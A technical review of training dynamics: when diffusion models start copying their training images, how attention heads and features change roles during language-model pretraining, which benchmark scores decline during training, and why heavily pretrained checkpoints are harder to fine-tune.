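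The network therefore produces new images only if it does not reach the lowest training loss. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) contains a proof that the true score does not minimise the loss on a finite training set. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) contrast diffusion models, which can only copy their training set if they fit it perfectly, with classifiers, which can fit every training label and still do well on new inputs.

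### When each stage begins

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long networks take to reach each stage. They trained U-Nets, a common type of network for image generation, on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. The networks had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, and each trained for at least two million steps. At 40 points in each run, the researchers generated 10,000 images and measured two things:

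- **Quality.** The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better.
- **Copying.** A generated image counts as a copy if the closest training image is less than a third as far away as the second closest. Distances of 2 and 9 indicate a copy, while distances of 8 and 9 do not.

In the network with 4 million parameters, image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps, regardless of training set size. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 training images, for example, none of the network's images were copies at step 190,000, but 47% were at step 1.62 million. The table applies these two numbers, 100,000 steps and 300 steps per image, to training sets of different sizes.

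| Training images | Good images from step | Copies from step | Safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100,000 | 77,000 | None |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1.23 million | 1.13 million steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.83 million | 9.73 million steps |

The last row may be too simple. In the real run with 32,768 images, the loss on new faces was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that a network with enough training images cannot copy them however long it trains, because it is too small to represent the copying solution. *Provable Separations* supports this with a proof that the network needed for copying must grow with the training set. Such a limit would resemble the proposed upper limit on how many Markov chains a transformer can memorise.

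Unlike in the regression task, an ordinary validation set gives advance warning of copying here. The losses on training and held-out faces first fell together, then the held-out loss began to rise. Copies appeared only some time later, because the network has to overfit for a while before its errors turn generated images into copies.

### Shared patterns are quick to learn and single images are slow

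To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a random-feature network, in which only the output weights learn. Training such a network splits into independent directions, each of which is a combination of output weights that learns at its own constant rate. After a training time T, the share of a direction's error that remains is

e^(−λT),

where λ is the direction's eigenvalue. Learning a direction therefore takes a time of about 1/λ.

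When the network and the training set are both large, the eigenvalues that matter form two groups. There are as many large eigenvalues as pixels, and their size does not depend on n, the number of training images. Their directions correspond to the smooth part of the score, which is almost the same for any sample of images. There are as many small eigenvalues as training images, and they shrink in proportion to 1/n. Their directions correspond to the part of the score that pulls sharply towards individual training images.

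Suppose λ is 1 for a shared pattern and 0.001 for the details of one image. At T = 5, the network has learned 99.3% of the shared pattern but only 0.5% of the details. It doesn't learn 63% of the details until T = 1,000, or T = 2,000 if the training set is twice as large.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, give a simple reason for the small eigenvalues. At low noise levels, the noisy versions of each training image form a small cloud around it, and the clouds do not overlap. The pull towards an image exists only inside its own cloud, which contains 1/n of the training examples, so only a small part of the training signal carries information about it. In kernel regression, the time needed to learn this pull completely is at least

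constant × n / σ^ν.

The exponent ν depends on the kernel. It is 1 for a standard type of extremely wide network, so halving the noise level doubles the time, and 2 for random features, so halving the noise level quadruples it. The bound applies to the slowest part of learning the pull, so some copying could still happen earlier. But networks with one hidden layer followed the predicted scaling closely, even when they could learn features.

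*First Learn, Then Memorize* traces the slow group to the repeated use of each image with different noise. In the kernel calculations, the group appears only when each image has several noisy versions, and its directions line up with the noise that differs between those versions. In the polynomial account of regression, by contrast, memorising comes only from higher-degree terms.

An experiment also provides direct evidence that the slow directions cause copying. A U-Net trained on 256 faces produced no copies for 10,000 steps when a penalty held back only these directions. Without the penalty, about half of the generated images were copies. The penalty did not raise the loss on new images.

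### The same law in larger models and in text

Favero and colleagues trained networks with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Copying again started at a time roughly proportional to the number of training images. At the end of training, 1% of the images generated by the network with the largest training set were copies, compared with all of the images from networks with smaller sets. The network with the largest set produced its best images just as the held-out loss began to rise, and it was not yet producing copies.

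Favero and colleagues trained two diffusion models on sets of 2,048 faces with no image in common, then had both generate images from the same starting noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical images. Later, their images diverged as each model's output became more like its own training set. The models had first learned something about faces in general, although many of the early images were not fully coherent.

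Diffusion also works for text. The "noise" hides characters, and the network learns to fill them in. Favero and colleagues trained a transformer with 165 million parameters on 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 characters long. The loss on held-out text fell until a time proportional to the number of passages, then rose as the model began to reproduce the passages with only a few wrong characters.

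### Copying can start before the deepest rules are learned

It is hard to tell how much of the structure of faces a network has learned, so Favero and colleagues also used an artificial grammar with known rules. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on for five levels, producing a string of 32 visible symbols. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand in three ways. The lowest-level rules govern neighbouring pairs, and the highest-level rules govern how the two halves of the string fit together.

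Learning the rules up to level ℓ takes roughly 16 × 3^(ℓ+1) training strings. That is about 144 for the first level, 432 for the second, 1,296 for the third, 3,888 for the fourth and 11,664 for the fifth.

With 1,024 training strings, the network learned the first two levels while it was still producing new strings. Its errors on the fourth and fifth levels became rare only when it started copying the training strings, because a copied string obeys every rule. On a test that checked only whether strings were grammatical, copying would therefore look like progress in learning the rules.

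Training for longer could not make up for having too little data. In an easier grammar with three levels, the formula gives about 4,096 strings. Before it began to copy, a network trained on 16,384 strings learned to produce new strings, fewer than 15% of which broke a rule. A network trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only by copying.

### What moves the start of copying

The figure of 300 steps per image applies only to one set-up. Bonnaire and colleagues used a basic form of gradient descent, whereas most developers train diffusion models with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. When the researchers tried Adam on artificial data, both stages began after far fewer steps, but the number of steps before copying began was still proportional to the number of examples.

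Larger networks start to copy sooner. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling the width of the network halved both the time to good images and the time to copying, so the time between them also halved. Marion and Wu found that larger networks copied earlier across sizes from 3 to 201 million parameters, but also made better images before they began to copy. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found that wider networks needed more training images before they produced new images instead of copies.

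The evidence conflicts on whether the number of times the network sees each image determines when copying starts. With 512 images per step, 300 steps per training image amounts to about 150,000 views of each image before copying starts, whatever the size of the training set. This suggests that the number of views determines the timing. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used all the training images at every step, so the network saw each image once per step. A larger training set still delayed copying in proportion to its size. Favero and colleagues likewise found that batch size made almost no difference to the number of steps before copying started.

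Marion and Wu, however, varied the batch size from 16 to 128 and found that doubling it halved the number of steps before copying began. The groups used different networks and ranges of batch sizes, so both results may be right for their own settings. Either way, a stopping time measured in steps may not carry over to another batch size.

Copying also starts earlier for some images than for others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that networks trained on artificial data without duplicates copied typical examples sooner than rare ones. They also reproduced parts of examples before whole ones.

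Researchers also disagree about which noise levels matter most. Bonnaire et al. and Favero et al. focus their explanations on low noise, but *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) places the main risk of copying at intermediate levels. If that is right, a developer who checks the held-out loss only at low noise could miss the most important change.

### Do large models reach the copying stage?

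Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large models seldom copy because training ends long before copying would begin. They struggled to find a set-up that produced both reasonable images and eventual copying, because standard training on large datasets did not reach the copying stage. But they present the claim about practical models as a conjecture, and it extrapolates from small datasets to very large ones. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats it as an open question whether diffusion models truly generalise at all.

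Stable Diffusion, a widely used public image generator, does copy some of its training images. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues extracted 94 training images from it, and found 109 near-copies when they checked by eye. They chose captions of images that occurred many times in the training data, so the result does not show that the model had begun to copy ordinary images.

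The argument about clouds of noisy images suggests why duplicates are at greater risk of being copied. An image that occurs k times in a training set of n images makes up k/n of the data instead of 1/n, so the model should start copying it after about 1/k as much training. An image that occurs 1,000 times in a collection of a billion would then be copied about as early as a unique image in a collection of a million. This extends the argument of Favero and colleagues, who assume that all training images are different and did not test this prediction.

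Captions add to the risk of copying. When a prompt is the caption of a memorised image, the network's ordinary predictions steer generation towards that image, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026).

Copying is much easier to produce by fine-tuning a finished model on a small collection of images. Favero and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion and up to 8,192 captioned images. For the full set, they placed the stopping point at step 8,192, when the model, training on 16 images per step, had seen each image only about 16 times. By step 262,144, the average similarity between generated images and their closest training images had doubled, and some generated images were clear copies.

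### Early stopping, privacy and copyright

The most useful signal for stopping is the loss on held-out images, because it rises before copies become common. Short runs on small datasets can also help predict when to stop. Favero and colleagues fitted the law to runs with at most 2,048 CIFAR-10 images and predicted the start of copying for 16,384 images with an error of 12%.

Quality scores such as FID are a less reliable sign of copying. Marion and Wu found almost the same FID whether they compared the generated images with training images or with images outside the training set, even as the network went from creating new images to copying its training data. In some runs, FID also improved, worsened and then improved again. They could not find the cause, and they did not see this pattern in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection. A worsening FID is therefore weak evidence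 that copying has begun, and a good FID does not show that the images are new.

Early stopping also doesn't guarantee that an individual training image won't be copied, and for a private photograph even one copy may be too many. If none of 10,000 generated images is a copy, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 copies in a million images.

The usual test for copying compares a generated image's distance to the closest training image with its distance to the second closest. It misses copies of an image that occurs twice in the training data, because both are then equally close. It can also miss a new picture that contains a recognisable part of a training image, which may matter for copyright.

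People who build on a finished model cannot choose when its original training stopped, so *You Don't Need All That Attention* proposes a method that steers generation away from memorised images. Other methods change the trained network itself. The one in *Provable Separations* removes some of the network's weights, which reduced copying without lowering image quality.

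## Are mechanisms replaced while real language models are trained?

Components inside real language models change roles during pretraining, but the abilities they support usually survive. The one clear exception is narrow. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) found in *Dual Process Learning* that language models learn early in training to infer an unknown token's part of speech from the rest of the sentence, and then lose this ability. No study published by early December 2026 appears to report that a large language model lost in-context learning (ICL) altogether.

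Three kinds of change are easy to confuse. Suppose a language model completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "are".

- **A component changes role.** The attention head that picked out the subject starts doing something else, and another head takes over.
- **An algorithm is replaced.** The model used to recognise particular words that often come before "are". Now it works out whether the subject is plural. The answer stays the same.
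- **A behaviour is lost.** The model starts to answer "is".

In the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues, all three happened together. In larger models, the first often happens without the other two.

### Guessing the part of speech of an unknown word

A reader of "The gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" is an adjective without knowing either word. Anand and colleagues tested whether the MultiBERTs can do this too. The MultiBERTs are repeated training runs of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, with checkpoints from throughout training.

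The test used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input. For every layer and checkpoint, Anand and colleagues trained a probe to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary English sentences. They then applied it to short sentences of a fixed form:

| Test sentence | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The dog is happy | Nothing about the strategy, since context and stored knowledge agree |
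| The happy is dog | Context makes "happy" a noun, while stored knowledge makes it an adjective |
| The [random vector] is [random vector] | Only context can give the right answer |

In the layer where the probe worked best on ordinary text, accuracy on the random vectors rose sharply early in training and fell to chance by the end. On the swapped sentences, the probe's answers came to depend less on a word's position and more on the word itself. Anand and colleagues also saw accuracy on the random vectors fade in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token.

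A probe does not measure what a model would output. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Read Out* that at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could identify almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The MultiBERT test also has a problem because its probe learns from ordinary words. Once the network stores each word's part of speech, the probe may rely on that and fail on random vectors even if some information from the context remains.

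A second experiment avoids both problems because it scores the network's answers directly. Anand and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial language with 10,000 words. Given a sentence and a query word, the network had to fill in three hidden words. For "dog is happy" and the query "dog", the answer is "happy dog dog". For the query "happy", it is "happy happy happy". A tenth of the words could be either nouns or adjectives, so the network could reach at most 95% accuracy from memory alone, but 100% by using context. Without these ambiguous words, it never learned to use the context.

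Accuracy on random vectors again peaked early and then collapsed, however common or rare the words were in training. In most cases the networks could still use context for words seen in training. Anand and colleagues distinguish structural ICL, which works even for unknown tokens, from conditional ICL, which may depend on what the network has stored about the tokens. Structural ICL always faded, but conditional ICL disappeared completely only when word frequencies were very skewed (a Zipf exponent of 1.5, compared with about 1 in natural text). The network then memorised the common words and failed on the rare ones, but its overall accuracy stayed high because the rare words seldom appeared.

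### Resetting the embeddings

This network stored each word's part of speech in its embeddings, the input vectors for words. Anand and colleagues tried to preserve structural ICL with active forgetting, a technique other researchers had developed to help models adapt to new languages. Every 1,000 steps, the training program replaces all the embeddings with new random vectors, so the network cannot rely on information stored in them for long and regularly trains on unfamiliar vectors. With active forgetting, the network answered almost perfectly on random vectors it had never seen, at every level of skew.

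However, the network can no longer memorise anything useful about its words. Temporary forgetting solves this by resetting the embeddings only during the first part of training. With well-chosen settings, the network used stored knowledge for common words and context for rare and unknown ones. A longer period of resets made it rely more on context, while a short one preserved structural ICL only some of the time. The ability could survive a return to ordinary training, so memorising does not always destroy it. L2 regularization, which made ICL last in the character-labelling task, did not protect structural ICL here.

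A variant also worked on a language model that was already trained. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At each step, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random vectors, then restored the original embeddings after the update. The model became much better at simple logic problems that contained an unknown token, while ordinary fine-tuning did not have this effect. They did not test resets in large-scale pretraining.

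### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in ICL in general, not just in copying. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. An FV head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can make a model perform the task without any examples by adding this representation to the model's internal activity.

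Each type has its own test:

- **Induction score.** The model reads 50 random tokens twice. The score is the average share of attention that a head, on the second pass, gives to the token that followed the current one the first time.
- **FV score.** The researchers record a head's average output on prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:". They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.

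In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both tests, and in the rest the two groups overlapped by only 5–15%. But the scores are related, since a typical FV head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads. Similarly, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that only some of the heads that carried the task in GPT-J also behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

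Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads matter by giving the model ten examples of each task and disabling selected heads, replacing their outputs with their averages. Disabling FV heads reduced accuracy far more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. They then repeated the test without disabling any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

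Part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from what they measured. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than FV heads for the broader measure of ICL, the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The way a model is built also matters. Kapl and colleagues found that, on tasks with examples, disabling the heads with the highest induction scores hurt performance more in models that reuse layers, or that start shallow and grow, than in an ordinary transformer.

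Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many of the eventual FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

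Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. Induction may help heads learn the more effective FV mechanism, which then replaces it. This would explain why heads change from induction to FV and not the reverse, but not why some FV heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the changing heads may combine induction with other functions, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. In that case, disabling FV heads with little induction behaviour should do less harm, but it did considerable harm. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether FV heads still form, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

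Either way, components changed roles but no ability was lost, since accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt kept rising throughout training. A better way of learning from context seems to have replaced an earlier one, whereas in the small character-labelling networks, stored labels replaced learning from context.

### Heads change while the algorithm stays

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, checked directly whether an algorithm survives when its components change. They tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was of the kind that Dahiya and Blondin used: John and Mary visit a shop, John hands over a drink, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. By the end of training, the models solved it in three steps:

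1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads pass on a signal to avoid "John".
3. The last group copies "Mary" or lowers the probability of "John".

Tigges and colleagues measured how much a model relied on each step by disrupting the heads responsible for it, then disrupting all the heads that could affect the same part of the circuit. The first disruption generally did more than 50% as much damage as the second, and more than 70% as much for the last step. This ratio stayed stable from the time the circuit formed until the end of training.

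Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Another head, which raised the probability of the next item in a series ("Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this function near the end of training, just as a third head became better at it. Performance on all four tasks generally stayed level or improved. Only the smallest model declined markedly, getting worse at matching verbs to their subjects late in training.

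This is good evidence that a component can change role while the algorithm stays the same, but only for one simple task in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may behave differently.

A larger model shows even more turnover. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examined how OLMo-7B recalls facts, such as the capital of Canada, at 40 checkpoints and at the end of training. The number of attention heads involved grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The heads used only for particular answers changed the most. At the last checkpoint before the final model, their overlap with the final set was 0.2, where 1 means identical, though that checkpoint came less than a third of the way through training and left plenty of time for change. The multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) were steadier. Accuracy reached 80%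 by step 25,000 on facts about places and by step 70,000 on people's names, so the roles were changing while the model was getting better at the task.

### How many features disappear?

A single head can do several things at once, so researchers also track smaller units called features. A feature is a direction in a network's internal vectors that corresponds to some pattern in the input, such as a plural noun. A crosscoder finds features that several checkpoints share. It approximates the internal vector at checkpoint t as

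f₁ × d₁(t) + f₂ × d₂(t) + …,

where fᵢ measures how strongly feature i responds to the current token and dᵢ(t) is its direction at that checkpoint. If dᵢ(t) shrinks almost to zero, the feature has disappeared.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually decayed. Others began to form mostly around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before that step. Ge and colleagues do not report how many features vanished.

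He, Shen and colleagues tracked features in the weights that turn a model's last internal vector into a score for each token. In Pythia-1B, 24% of these features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02%. In Pythia-6.9B, nearly all the features persisted. Most of the early decay in Pythia-1B therefore depends on checkpoints from the first 0.2% of training, when the weights are still close to random.

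Features can also remain in a network but stop mattering for a task. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) estimated how much each feature helped one-billion-parameter models match verbs with their subjects. In one of these models, Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about the same until 286 billion, but the features behind it kept changing. One feature responded to the word fragment "-ans". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 53% came at 1 billion tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. Features for broader categories, such as prepositions and nouns formed from verbs, became more important.

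Training may have replaced the algorithm here without changing the behaviour. Ge and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia-160M, where different features contributed most to the same kind of task at different points in training. But both studies looked mainly at a middle layer and neither traced the whole computation, so the model could instead be running one algorithm on increasingly refined inputs. Bayazit and colleagues report clusters and examples but don't give the overall share of features that disappeared.

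### Has a large language model lost in-context learning?

The available evidence suggests that mechanisms are not replaced. Accuracy rises in Pythia, and Kapl and colleagues found that three-billion-parameter models made good use of their context at the end of training, both to predict text and to solve maths problems with examples. Induction heads also survive. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores of 0.87 to 0.98 for the strongest induction head in eight small, fully trained models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing induction heads from fully trained language models made them worse at recalling a list in order.

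In Pythia 70M, one of the eight models, the strongest induction head scored 0.87. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reported a score of only 0.36 for this model late in training. The two studies may have used different tests or versions of the model, but the higher score makes the apparent loss of its induction heads less certain.

The benefit from induction heads can also shrink without the model losing them. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), some models had a short round of training on text before their main training. After 10 million words of main training, their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 45% lower than in models that started from random weights. After 300 million words, it was only 1% lower. Most of the early advantage came from an induction circuit, and the gap narrowed because the other models learned from the data what the circuit had provided.

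Natural text may preserve ICL because it constantly introduces new names and facts that a model cannot have memorised. In the artificial language of Anand and colleagues, conditional ICL vanished only when a few common words dominated the data far more than they do in real text, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the Pythia models trained on only 300 billion tokens, so their checkpoints cannot rule out a decline in much longer runs.

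## Which abilities of language models decline during pretraining?

Most of the abilities that developers measure improve throughout pretraining. The clearest declines occur on tests where the right answer goes against a common pattern in text, such as writing a famous quotation with a changed ending. As a model learns the pattern better, it becomes more likely to give the wrong answer, so a falling score does not always mean the model has lost an ability. Other scores dip early and then recover, and some fall only after fine-tuning.

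### Tests on which longer training hurts

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked for declines by testing eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points each between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. Two of their 12 multiple-choice tests were versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The other ten had won the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tests on which larger models do worse.

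The 12-billion-parameter model declined on eight of the 12 tests. On five of these, larger models generally lost more accuracy as training went on:

| Test | Right answer | Pattern that favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | A famous quotation with the new ending that the prompt requests | The usual ending |
| Pattern Match Suppression | A symbol that breaks an alternating sequence | The alternation |
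| Hindsight Neglect | A verdict on a bet based on its odds | Earlier examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose |
| TruthfulQA (two versions) | A true statement | A popular misconception |

The other three declines appeared only in the largest model or the largest two. One of these tests, Resisting Correction, requires the model to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes. Smaller models improved at this with training, and the largest was among the best before its score dropped. This looks more like the loss of a real ability, but the evidence is eight checkpoints from one training run, so random variation between checkpoints could explain some of the drop.

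Michaelov and Bergen compare their results with those of McKenzie and colleagues, who followed Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Models of similar size gave similar results. The two largest Anthropic models also began to decline on three tests where the Pythia models had shown no clear pattern, so which tests show a decline depends partly on model size.

### Is the ability gone, or does something outweigh it?

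In one Memo Trap question, the prompt is an instruction to write a quotation that ends in "heavy", followed by the words "Absence makes the heart grow". The right answer is "heavy", but the usual ending is "fonder". A model that has not yet learned the quotation is unlikely to strongly favor "fonder", so it can do well even if the instruction barely affects its output.

A simple calculation shows how the score can fall while the model gets better at following instructions. Suppose the model's preference is

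log(probability of "heavy" / probability of "fonder") = effect of the instruction − effect of the quotation.

Early in training, the instruction has an effect of 1 and the quotation has none, so the model gives "heavy" a probability of 73% in a choice between the two words. Later, the instruction's effect doubles to 2, but the quotation has an opposing effect of 4. The probability of "heavy" falls to 12%, so the model usually gets the question wrong even though it responds more strongly to the instruction.

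Researchers could distinguish this from a real loss by running each question with and without the instruction and tracking the difference. Michaelov and Bergen report only accuracy, which cannot separate the two effects.

A lower score on TruthfulQA can reflect more knowledge of misconceptions rather than less knowledge of facts. The score depends on which answer the model assigns a higher probability, and a model that learns what people often write may also learn their mistakes. For example, the true answer to a question about what to take for a viral infection recommends rest and fluids, while a false one recommends antibiotics.

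Like Pythia, Amber, a model with 7 billion parameters, declined on TruthfulQA during training. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, tested 360 checkpoints of Amber and found that its scores on ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage) rose throughout. A change in the data mixture is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because the researchers had shuffled all the training data before dividing it into chunks. In a small Hindi model, however, TruthfulQA scores fluctuated so much that *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) questions whether the test reliably measures progress.

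Amber's scores also show how a decline near chance can mislead. *The Fine Line* (2024) lists the model's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each. Amber scored 28.4% after training on 302 billion tokens, 24.8% after 499 billion and 42.0% after 1.3 trillion. Guessing gives 25%, so the model had hardly any ability to lose before the dip.

Whether an ability appears to decline can also depend on how it is tested. In *The Fine Line*, Amber's scores on two sets of ARC questions stayed between 23% and 34% for the first trillion tokens, and the score on the easier set dipped during that period. Liu and colleagues found that the same model's ARC scores rose steadily. The two groups probably presented or scored the questions differently.

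### Copying develops before its correction

For a period early in training, Pythia-160M gave the repeated name, "John", a higher probability than the right answer, "Mary", in the task about John, Mary and the drink. Dahiya and Blondin attribute this to some attention heads learning to copy the repeated name before another head learns to suppress it.

Three experiments support this explanation:

- **Removing the copying.** The researchers identified the harmful heads on one set of prompts. On other prompts, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name was repeated. This shifted the preference towards the right name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.
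- **Changing the name that the heads copy.** At the first "John", they gave these heads the internal information for a different name. The heads' output shifted towards that name, so the heads were copying a specific name.
- **Transplanting the suppressing head.** At step 2,000, the head that later suppresses the repeated name gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later, it gave 85%. When the researchers put this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%.

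The transplant closed only 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences, so other changes also contributed to the recovery. The final model was still 78% accurate when the researchers replaced this head's output with an average.

Accuracy also fell to 34.2% with new names and sentence patterns, so the choice of prompts does not explain the dip. But the scoring method makes the error look more important than it was, because it compares only two names, and the model would rarely have written either. At the lowest point, the model gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%.

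Two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B, another public language model, show related changes. In each, the internal signal from the repetition hurts performance early in training and helps later. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that these models use the same heads, and they do not know why copying develops first.

### Temporary dips in Chinese grammar

Some grammar scores also dip and recover. For *ZhoBLiMP* (2024), Liu, Shen and colleagues wrote 118 types of Chinese sentence pair, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 3 billion tokens from Chinese books. Training each size with three random seeds gave them 705 checkpoints to test. In at least four of 15 areas of grammar, average accuracy dropped slightly over the first 100 million tokens and then rose.

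In one type of pair, both sentences are questions about what someone will do, but the acceptable one has the subject "that man" and the other has "any man". During the first million tokens of training, a model with 410 million parameters came to assign a higher probability to "any man" than to "that man", and about the same probability to the rest of either sentence, so its accuracy fell. Later it assigned a higher probability to the acceptable subject, and then also to the rest of the acceptable sentence.

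The researchers suggest that models learn which words go together in a phrase before they learn how distant parts of a sentence fit together. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) describes a similar order in English models, which first learn the statistics of short word sequences.

The scoring method could affect some of these curves. A model passes if the acceptable sentence has the higher average log-probability per token, which can favour longer sentences. For example, a 10-token sentence with a total log-probability of −20 averages −2.0. A 12-token sentence with a total of −21 is less probable but scores higher, because it averages −1.75. Length is unlikely to explain the result for the pair above, whose sentences differ by only one word, but some other pairs do differ in length. The formula that the researchers fitted to their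 results also includes a term for a dip, so the evidence for a decline is in the measured points rather than the smooth curves.

### Later checkpoints can be harder to fine-tune

Longer pretraining can improve a model and still leave it worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call this "catastrophic overtraining". They fine-tuned OLMo-1B to follow instructions, starting from different pretraining checkpoints. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it did up to 3% worse than the earlier checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC. Its performance was then at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers did not see this decline in the 7-billion-parameter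 OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is "progressive sensitivity", which means that the same change to the weights does more damage later in pretraining. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this approximation for the damage:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (size of the weight change)² × curvature.

The curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards in the direction of the change. The following made-up numbers show how a better model can become the worse one:

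| Checkpoint | Loss before | Curvature | Loss after a change of size 1 | Loss after a change of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.50 | 0.2 | 2.60 | 2.525 |
| Later | 2.45 | 0.4 | 2.65 | 2.50 |

The later checkpoint loses its lead after the large change but keeps it after the small one. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can therefore prevent the decline, but the model may then learn the new task less well.

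Springer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why sensitivity might grow. In a simplified two-layer network, pretraining adds features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each new feature lowers the loss but is also one more thing that random changes to the weights can disrupt. Once the remaining features are weak enough, the added damage from such changes outweighs the benefit of learning another feature.

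### More tokens or a lower learning rate?

The learning rate gradually fell during the single run that produced the OLMo-1B checkpoints, so later checkpoints had both more training and a lower learning rate. To separate these factors, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive to random noise in their weights and to fine-tuning.

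Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, emphasize the learning rate more. They studied SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of its training. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that period and then jumped when the learning rate fell. At the same point, fine-tuning began to cause much more forgetting. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

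Researchers have had a similar dispute about quantization, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) trained models with 160 million parameters, keeping the learning rate constant until near the end and then lowering it. After this drop, quantization did about the same damage to all the models, although some had trained on roughly ten times as many tokens as others. When the learning rate instead fell gradually throughout training, the damage depended on the length of the run.

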